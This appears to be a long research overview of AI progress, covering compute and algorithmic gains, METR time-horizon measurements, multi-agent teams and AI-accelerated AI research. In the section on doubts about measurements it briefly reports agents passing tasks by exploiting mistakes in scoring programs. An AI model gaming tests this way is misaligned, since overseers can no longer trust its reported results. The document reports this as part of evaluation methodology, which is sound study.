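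The figure of 5,000 is probably too high. At fivefold a year, compute would take more than five years to grow that much, and the data cover two and a half. Llama 2 70B is also a low starting point, since the stronger GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The compute for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 operations, is an outside estimate, and a year after its release Bengio and colleagues wrote only that the largest runs had likely passed 10^26. When Mertens and colleagues removed the models with estimates from that source, compute was still the main factor at the frontier, so I trust that finding more than the figure of 5,000.

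The study leaves open how much the leading companies gain from their own methods, because its estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Mertens and colleagues also excluded reasoning models, because they had no data on how much compute those models use to answer.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Multiplying compute by a gain from better methods assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing recent improvements from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than two. All of them together, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of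 7.9. Adding generous estimates for better data and other changes they didn't test raised the total to 76, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, and the transformers' advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2023, the combined gains from all methods come to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain comes from switching to transformers and adopting Hoffmann's advice on balancing model size and data.

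The contributions of compute and methods are hard to separate when a method saves proportionally more compute in larger runs. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed tenfold in a training run of 10^20 operations and 100-fold in a run of 10^24. A company that adopts it and then expands its runs from the first size to the second will appear to have improved its methods another tenfold, without any new invention. Attributing that extra gain to either compute or methods in growth accounting is arbitrary, because it required both.

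The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, which means no progress against that baseline.

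*Algorithmic progress in language models* had considered gains that depend on scale but left them out of its main model because they seemed negligible in the historical data. But compute and release dates rose together over those years, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. Gundlach and colleagues have better evidence on this point because an experiment can vary one and hold the other fixed. Their exact numbers are much less certain. Their largest LSTM runs used under 10^17 operations, but they extrapolate to 10^22, and they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap.

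Much compute also goes into testing new methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments and other training.

### If compute stopped growing

Gundlach and colleagues think that if compute stopped growing, progress in methods would slow too. Companies would no longer get the extra gains that come with larger runs, and they would find it harder to discover methods that look mediocre in small tests and work well only in large ones. Under the usual accounting, methods would keep improving at the same rate, and effective compute would still grow threefold a year.

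Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference with two formulas, in which C is capability, A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. The usual formula is C = A × T. The extreme alternative is C = min(A, T) × T, where methods help only if there is enough compute to use them. If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000 under either formula. Doubling A alone then raises C to 20,000 under the first formula but does not change it under the second.

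They also reasonably reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount, as university groups with few chips already do.

A competition called the NanoGPT speedrun gives some idea of what they might achieve. Contestants use the same data and eight chips to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as they can. Gundlach compared their records with the original GPT-2 and found that the compute required fell about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.2-fold with better use of data. This suggests progress would continue without more compute, but far more slowly than the 15-fold growth in the earlier example. Some of the contestants' tricks probably wouldn't work in larger models, and researchers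 forced to work with limited compute might do better than hobbyists.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Since 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning and into letting models think before they answer. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have with ten times the training compute. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from what it did after pretraining.

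Over the same period, progress from pretraining seemed to be slowing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies no longer saw enough return from larger pretraining runs, and many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. But Transformer argues that the race to scale up pretraining isn't over, and SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems.

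The compute used for reinforcement learning could grow very quickly at first because it started small. If a company uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning, it can increase reinforcement learning tenfold while raising its total compute by only 9%. Another tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and after that reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute. Outsiders don't know how close the leading companies are to this point. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished and that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce.

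Longer thinking has a different limit, because the company pays for it with every answer. Each equal gain in accuracy tends to require multiplying the length of the thinking, so each gain costs more than the last. A hundredfold increase would be far too expensive for everyday chatbot questions, but it can be worthwhile when a single answer is valuable. Genewein and colleagues give examples of results that AI now reaches only at high cost, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force.

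### Limits to 2030

Bengio and colleagues estimate that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will by 2030 use about 3,000 times as much as they did when the report came out in February 2026. They also cite forecasts of 125-fold growth by 2030 without hard limits in energy, chips or data, which is about 2.6-fold a year over five years. If methods also improve threefold a year, effective compute would grow about eightfold a year at that slower rate, compared with 15-fold if training compute grows fivefold.

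**Power.** On current trends, the largest training run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, enough for millions of American homes. The planned Stargate data centre, which OpenAI will use, is about 1.2 gigawatts. Bengio and colleagues expect the United States to build enough capacity for runs of about 10 gigawatts, which covers only the lower half of the range. Local opposition could reduce that capacity. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, much less than the $500 billion planned for Stargate.

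**Chips.** A new chip factory takes three to five years to build. Even so, Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis in which chip production would allow a training run 100,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030, ten times as large as the trend requires. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows only about 3.3-fold a year. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of that stock must double about every 20 months unless the run also lasts longer, which can continue for a few years but not indefinitely.

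The public internet holds roughly 10^13 tokens of high-quality text, and the largest training sets are already close to that size. Video could add 100 to 1,000 times as many tokens, although a model learns less from a frame of video than from a paragraph of text. Models can also write their own training data in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers. In other fields, errors may build up as models train on each other's mistakes.

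Some efficient designs make the data shortage worse. Tramel (2026) notes in *Synthetic data powering pretraining* that mixture-of-experts models need more data than ordinary ones and suffer more from training repeatedly on the same text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that if AI began rapidly speeding up its own development, data shortages would slow the process without stopping it.

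In early 2026, the compute for a frontier training run cost about $500 million, and Bengio and colleagues expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Companies' total spending on compute is far higher because they also run experiments and serve customers. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

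If Anthropic's annual spending grew fourfold each year, it would rise from about $40 billion to more than $2.5 trillion by late 2029, more than most countries produce in a year. Customer revenue covers part of the industry's spending, but investors still finance much of it. Money therefore looks like the tightest of the four limits. It is also the hardest to forecast, because it depends on how much investors expect the next models to earn.

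## Agency: systems that act over many steps

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. Asked to fix a broken program, an ordinary chatbot suggests a fix, while an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. A single question and answer shows only part of what a model can do. 80,000 Hours counts the software that lets models work as agents among its four drivers of progress.

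### What makes a system an agent

Researchers do not agree on how to define an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which requires a language model to direct its own process and choice of tools. The survey groups tests of agents under five headings: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency of memory and intentions over time. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents along four dimensions: autonomy, goal complexity, generality, and the ability to act directly on an environment.

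Four components matter most for what an agent can get done:

- goal pursuit: the system chooses actions because they bring a goal closer, and it changes its plan when something fails
- number of steps: how many actions it takes in a row, with later ones depending on the results of earlier ones
- tool use: what it can do besides write text, such as run code or search the web
- freedom from supervision: how much it does before a person has to approve or correct it

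Learning and generality aren't on this list. An agent can finish a long job without any lasting change to its weights, and a system that can only book flights may still be an agent.

A system can have a lot of one component of agency and little of another. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, notes that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone configures it, regardless of which tools it has. The complexity of the goals it can pursue depends on the underlying model, its memory, and how much text it can take in at once.

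Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe the basic loop with three formulas:

action = π(history)

observation = E(action)

new history = f(history, action, observation)

Here π is the model's way of choosing an action, E is the environment, and f adds the latest action and its result to the record. For example, the model searches a folder for a file name, the environment returns five matches, and the scaffold adds the search and the matches to the text the model reads before choosing its next action. An ordinary chatbot goes through the loop once per message.

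Autonomy is freedom from supervision, which is only one part of agency. A lawn sprinkler on a timer can run all summer with nobody watching, but it waters the grass even in the rain because it cannot pursue the goal of a healthy lawn. Intelligence is the ability to work out good answers. A model can solve a hard physics problem in one reply without having much agency, while a robot vacuum cleaner has some agency and very little intelligence. Automation is the use of machines to do work people used to do. Payroll software automates a lot of office work with no agency, and an agent that looks for new proofs may be doing work that nobody did before.

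The four components help with borderline cases. A chatbot that looks up the height of a bridge uses a tool, but it takes only a step or two before the user reads the answer. If the same chatbot runs 40 searches, notices that two sources disagree and looks for a third, it has much more agency, even though a search engine is still its only tool.

A fixed script can take each email a shop receives, ask a model whether it is a complaint, and forward complaints to the manager. It might process thousands of emails overnight unsupervised. But a programmer set the order of the steps, and the model performs only one of them. The script arguably meets OpenAI's definition but clearly fails Anthropic's. It is better described as automation, because it would keep forwarding complaints to the same person even if that manager left the company.

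A team consists of several agents that send each other messages or share a memory. Kim and colleagues count a system as a single agent if all its reasoning happens in one loop, even when the model checks its own work. A team can pursue a goal that is too large for any one member, so it makes sense to judge the team's agency as a whole. But ten copies of a chatbot that answer the same question and take a vote have no more agency than one copy.

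| System | Goal pursuit | Steps | Tools | Freedom from supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with one search | Little | One or two | A search engine | Little |
| Fixed script that calls a model | Almost none | Many, in a fixed order | Email | High |
| Coding agent | High | Many, chosen along the way | Files and running code | Depends on the set-up |
| Team of agents | High | Many, partly in parallel | Those of its members | Depends on the set-up |

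### How METR measures the time horizon

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of what agents can do, expresses their ability as the length of the tasks they can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople have shared the resulting chart online, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. An agent then attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and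 tools as the people, and a program scores the results.

METR then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. At a success rate of 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. At 80%, the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so log₂(t) = (α − 1.39)/β.

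Suppose an agent has α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, with t in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes, and its 80% horizon is about 13 minutes. It has a 77% chance of completing a 16-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a 256-minute task. The same agent's horizon is therefore about five times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. This helps explain why Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks of about half an hour, even though METR had just estimated a 50% horizon of more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

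A 64-minute horizon refers to the time a task takes people, and agents that succeed are usually several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR wants tasks that can't easily be split up, such as debugging a system where each repair uncovers a new fault, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

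### From minutes to a working week

METR's first results, from March 2025, showed that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A year contains 12/7 of these doubling periods, so the horizon grew by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The estimated doubling time since 2019 remained 196 days, which METR rounds up to seven months. But for models released since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days with the old tasks to 131 days with the new ones. At that rate, the horizon grows about 6.9-fold a year. The confidence interval runs from 107 to 161 days, so yearly growth could be between 4.8-fold and 10.6-fold. Starting from one hour, an agent's horizon after two years would be about 11 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 48 hours with a 131-day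 one.

Part of this change came from the choice of tasks. With the new set, METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR suspects that the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. For models released since 2024, the estimated doubling time is only 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year, but this estimate is based on even fewer models and has no uncertainty interval.

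| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
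| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | Beyond the reliable range |

The first five rows come from *Time Horizon 1.1*. They may be slightly off, because METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements in March 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR and doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

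On November 20, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), including results on much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. This would be tenfold growth a year, faster than METR's estimate for models since 2023 but slower than its estimate for models since 2024.

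### Doubts about the measurements

The January set of tasks had only 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them, using estimates for the rest. With so few long tasks, a few extra successes can change a strong model's horizon a lot, which is why the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 times the lower end. Adding long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two specialists on each of 50 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost over $1 million.

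Human times are uncertain for shorter tasks too. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of its tasks because it had no valid measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, which widened the intervals by 14%. METR also ignores people who tried a task and failed. Counting them implies that the tasks are harder than their recorded times suggest, which raises the agents' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

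The doubling time, though, changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same number doesn't change their growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better people, because it would then have underestimated the length of those tasks compared with easy ones. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

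Equal growth in the horizon also doesn't always mean equal growth in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks, replacing METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty with a flexible curve. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend, and when they plotted the models' abilities directly, the chart looked almost the same as METR's. But they see no reason to assume that the relationship between time and difficulty will hold for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the length of the longest task they studied.

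Some agents pass tasks by cheating, for example by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. METR looks for such runs by hand and with other models, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR rescores them. It has also removed or repaired tasks that were easy to cheat on. Any cheating reviewers miss makes the measured horizon too long.

The tasks are also much tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have results that a program can score. Ordinary work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of how an organisation does things. METR's timings therefore better reflect how long a new employee or freelancer would take than someone who knows the project, who would often be faster. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result. In one comparison from METR's *Notes*,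 software maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' code changes that passed automatic tests.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is far larger than this, using data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the horizon implied by METR's chart and the Epoch Capabilities Index is 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September 2026, the chart implies 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate is about 12 minutes.

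Naam had to extrapolate METR's chart to models that METR hadn't placed on it, so these numbers don't show an error in METR's own measurements. Some employee requests may also be impossible, which would lower success rates even for a perfect agent. Naam discusses this objection but keeps the conclusion. Even if the true gap is five times smaller, an agent's horizon on METR's tasks would still be several times its horizon on everyday research work. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and it warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do every job.

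### Tools release ability a model already has

There are three main arguments that agency speeds up AI progress, and they concern scaffolds, training and teams. The argument from scaffolds has three steps:

1. A model often knows how to do a task that it can't finish in one reply, because it can't open files, run code or see its own mistakes.
2. Tools and a scaffold let it do these things.
3. The same weights can therefore complete tasks that the model failed at before, which counts as a gain in capability.

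The gains are hard to measure because companies tend to release new models and new scaffolds together. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model, with an updated scaffold, completes tasks on a web benchmark 1.9 times as fast as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol set-up. On another computer-use benchmark, OpenAI credits the model itself with cutting the time per task from about 75 minutes to about 40, while the score rose from 65.7% to 72.6%. This suggests that much of the gain in speed probably came from the model.

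In January 2026, METR moved its tests to a new software system, which changed the scaffold but not the models. On the old tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 with the new system, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Of five models, only o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old system. On the new tasks, the two systems gave almost identical results, at 116 and 119 minutes for o3. Such small differences would be surprising if scaffolds were behind most of the recent growth.

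A defender of the argument can reply that METR compared two good scaffolds, when the important comparison is between a scaffold and none. A model that can't edit a file would indeed fail most of METR's tasks, however much it knew about programming. But that makes scaffolds look more like a large one-off gain than a source of steady growth. The horizon grew more than fivefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, far more than METR saw from changing its software, so most of that growth must have come from the models.

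### Long tasks give models something new to learn from

Agency could also explain why the models themselves got better:

1. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with results that a program can score.
2. Agents can attempt long tasks of this kind, such as getting a large program to pass its tests.
3. Rewards for successful attempts teach a model to plan, check its work and recover from errors, which ordinary text rarely shows step by step.
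4. These habits also help the model with tasks that it did not train on.

If all four steps are right, agency is a feedback loop as well as a channel, because each generation of agents produces experience that developers can use to train the next. This also eases the shortage of training text. The evidence fits the first three steps quite well. The speed-up in Epoch AI's test was mainly in programming and mathematics, where such scoring is easy. The growth of METR's time horizon also suggests that models have become better at carrying out long tasks. However, Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

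The fourth step is the weakest. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, explains that reinforcement learning is hard to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. If training on checkable tasks taught good judgment in general, the models should have done better on these tests.

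METR did find similar exponential growth in several fields outside software, although the horizons were much longer in some fields than in others. But developers may have trained models in those fields too, in which case the skills didn't need to carry over from programming. The measure also works poorly in some of these fields. In video understanding, for example, METR found that how long a task takes a person is a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed at it.

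Longer tasks also give less feedback for the computing power they use. An agent that spends an hour on each attempt and learns only whether it passed gets 24 results a day, while a model that works on one-minute problems gets 1,440. Developers can run many attempts at once and give credit for partial progress, but each attempt still uses an hour of computing. So this driver probably weakens as tasks get longer, unless computing power grows or agents get faster at about the same rate.

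### Many agents can use more compute at once

The argument from teams is about turning computing power into results:

1. A single agent takes its steps one after another, so a developer can't make it finish a long job much sooner by adding chips.
2. Many hard problems have parts that different agents can work on, or several approaches that they can try at once.
3. If someone can check the parts, the team can keep what works and drop the rest.
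4. A developer with more chips can therefore run more agents and solve problems that one agent would not solve in a reasonable time.

Two mathematical results from September 2026 are the most striking examples. One is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and it is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and proved that a smooth outside force can make the speed of a fluid infinite. A computer has checked the proof. If every agent ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years for one agent.

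Anthropic described the other result in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026. Dozens of agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The agents had to write out every step in a form that a computer could check. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so they did not have to find out whether it was true or invent the main ideas.

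Both jobs suited teams unusually well. A long proof consists of many smaller statements, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each one, so one agent's mistake can't spread unnoticed to the rest. Neither run had a comparison group, so we can't tell whether 1,000 agents would have been enough for Navier–Stokes, or how many of the 10,000 contributed anything. Who had the central idea first is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, two months after OpenAI's result, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger one, a proof written with a lot of help from AI that the equations can break down even without an outside force.

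Controlled experiments show that adding agents often makes results worse. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, and gave the single agent and the teams the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents can analyze different parts of a company's accounts at the same time, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a game that requires planning, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. Each move in the game depends on the ones before it, so agents that have only part of the history interfere with each other.

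Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already scored above about 45%, because there was less to gain and coordination still added overhead. Mistakes multiplied 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately and 4.4-fold in those with a coordinator who checked the work. Kim and colleagues used such patterns to pick the best design for 87% of the combinations they had held back. Their formula was much less successful at predicting the scores themselves, explaining only 37% of the variation.

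Other experiments varied the number of agents. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), adding agents usually improved performance up to a point, then reduced it. On logic problems, adding agents reduced performance from the start, and the accuracy of one Llama model dropped by about 27% between one agent and eight. The amount of text to process grew with the square of the number of agents, as happens when every agent reads what every other agent writes. Eight agents then have 56 sets of messages to read in each round, and 10,000 would have about 100 million.

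*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared a single agent with teams of up to seven on command-line tasks. Larger teams helped only if the underlying model was good enough, and designs of medium complexity did best. In every design, the system consistently solved fewer than half of the tasks it solved at least once. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that for customer service and similar work involving a user, the burden of proof should be on whoever proposes a team.

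A better way of sharing information can remove some of these limits. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) attributes the poor results of large teams to agents having to read too much. Its system, ScaleMAS, limits how much each agent reads, and its performance kept improving up to 128 agents. Agents publish what they find and others build on it, without anyone assigning parts of the job. When agents had an 80% chance of dropping out, a group of eight scored 22% on one benchmark, while a single agent scored 2%. A coordinator can catch mistakes, but the whole team depends on it. A rival system that sent every result through one coordinator lost more than half of its score at a dropout rate of only 20%.

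The experiments and the mathematical results are mostly about different questions. Kim and colleagues held the computing budget fixed, so each agent in a team had less computing power than an agent working alone. This is the right test for a company that wants the best result for a given price. OpenAI had far more computing power than one agent could have used in 88 hours, and for a problem as famous as Navier–Stokes it could accept a lot of duplicated work. A team can then be worth running even if most of its members contribute nothing, as long as a program can identify the right answer when one of them finds it.

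## AI systems that speed up AI research

Developing a new AI model takes a lot of programming and a long series of experiments, and agents can now do much of this work. If they help a company build better agents sooner, those agents can help build the next generation, and progress might keep speeding up even without more staff or chips. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues trace the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

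The argument has three premises:

1. AI raises the output of AI researchers.
2. Higher research output makes AI more capable.
3. Each gain in capability raises research output by enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Good's conclusion depends heavily on the premise about new ideas. If the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, progress will slow, even if AI does all the research. The link from research to capability is less controversial, since better methods account for roughly half of the growth in effective compute. It could still weaken if many new methods help only in larger training runs and companies can't afford those runs.

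### The growth equation

Cunningham and colleagues start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. For AI, it gives the growth rate of methods:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

A is the quality of methods and R is research effort. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as methods improve. If both are 1, a company that has doubled the quality of its methods must double its research effort to keep improving them at the same percentage rate. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady growth has similarly required ever more research.

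Research effort includes both labour and the computing power that researchers use to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × E^0.45

L is research labour, whether by people or AI systems, and E is compute for experiments. Doubling L alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both L and E doubles the rate of progress.

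The feedback arises because better methods make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues show that acceleration sustains itself when

(λ/β) × p × q > 1

Here p is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and q is the percentage by which capability rises when methods improve by 1%. The formula holds the number of human researchers and the amount of compute fixed, so any acceleration has to come from AI.

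If λ/β is 1, research effort must grow by 1% for every 1% improvement in methods to keep methods improving at a constant exponential rate. If a 1% improvement leads, through better AI, to only 0.5% more effort, progress slows. If it leads to 1.2% more effort, progress speeds up.

Full automation does not appear in the inequality, so a company could automate all its research and still see progress slow down if the product is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues also have a larger version of the model in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. This added loop makes acceleration easier to sustain, but they expect it to work more slowly.

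### Trials with software developers

A randomised trial is the most direct way to test whether AI makes people more productive. METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source developers, using data from February to June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). According to METR's summary on 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts had predicted a cut of 38–39%. In a survey after the trial, the developers still overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

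These results are now out of date, since the best agents of early 2025 had a 50% time horizon of only an hour or two. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, working on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

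METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without, the kind where AI helps most. Other developers refused to take part, partly because METR had lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Participants who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

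METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence about how much more. Trials that require some work to be done without AI get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to take part. Even a perfect trial of programming would leave out much of AI research, such as deciding which experiments to run and waiting for the results.

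### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped with the speed of their work and, separately, with its value. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon may have saved weeks, but the project gains little if nobody needed the dashboard. Value is therefore closer to what matters for AI progress.

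The median respondent to METR's survey reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question's wording. Respondents thought this gain had been about 1.3x in March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5x in March 2027.

There are good reasons to think these answers are too high. Respondents recalled a 1.3x gain for March 2025, but in the trial that ran during the same months, AI slowed developers down, although the trial involved a different group of people. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported value gains of 10x or more. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

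I would put more weight on the rising trend than on the level. If people exaggerated by a similar factor every year, their answers would be too high, but the growth would be roughly right. But people may exaggerate more as AI gets more attention.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of this code. Anthropic warns that the 8x figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures quantity rather than quality.

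Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, examined what the figure implies for research. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. For example, if research output is the square root of code multiplied by other work, eight times as much code raises output about 2.8-fold. But equal quality is a strong assumption, because an engineer who can get code with little effort will also ask for code that was never worth writing by hand. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

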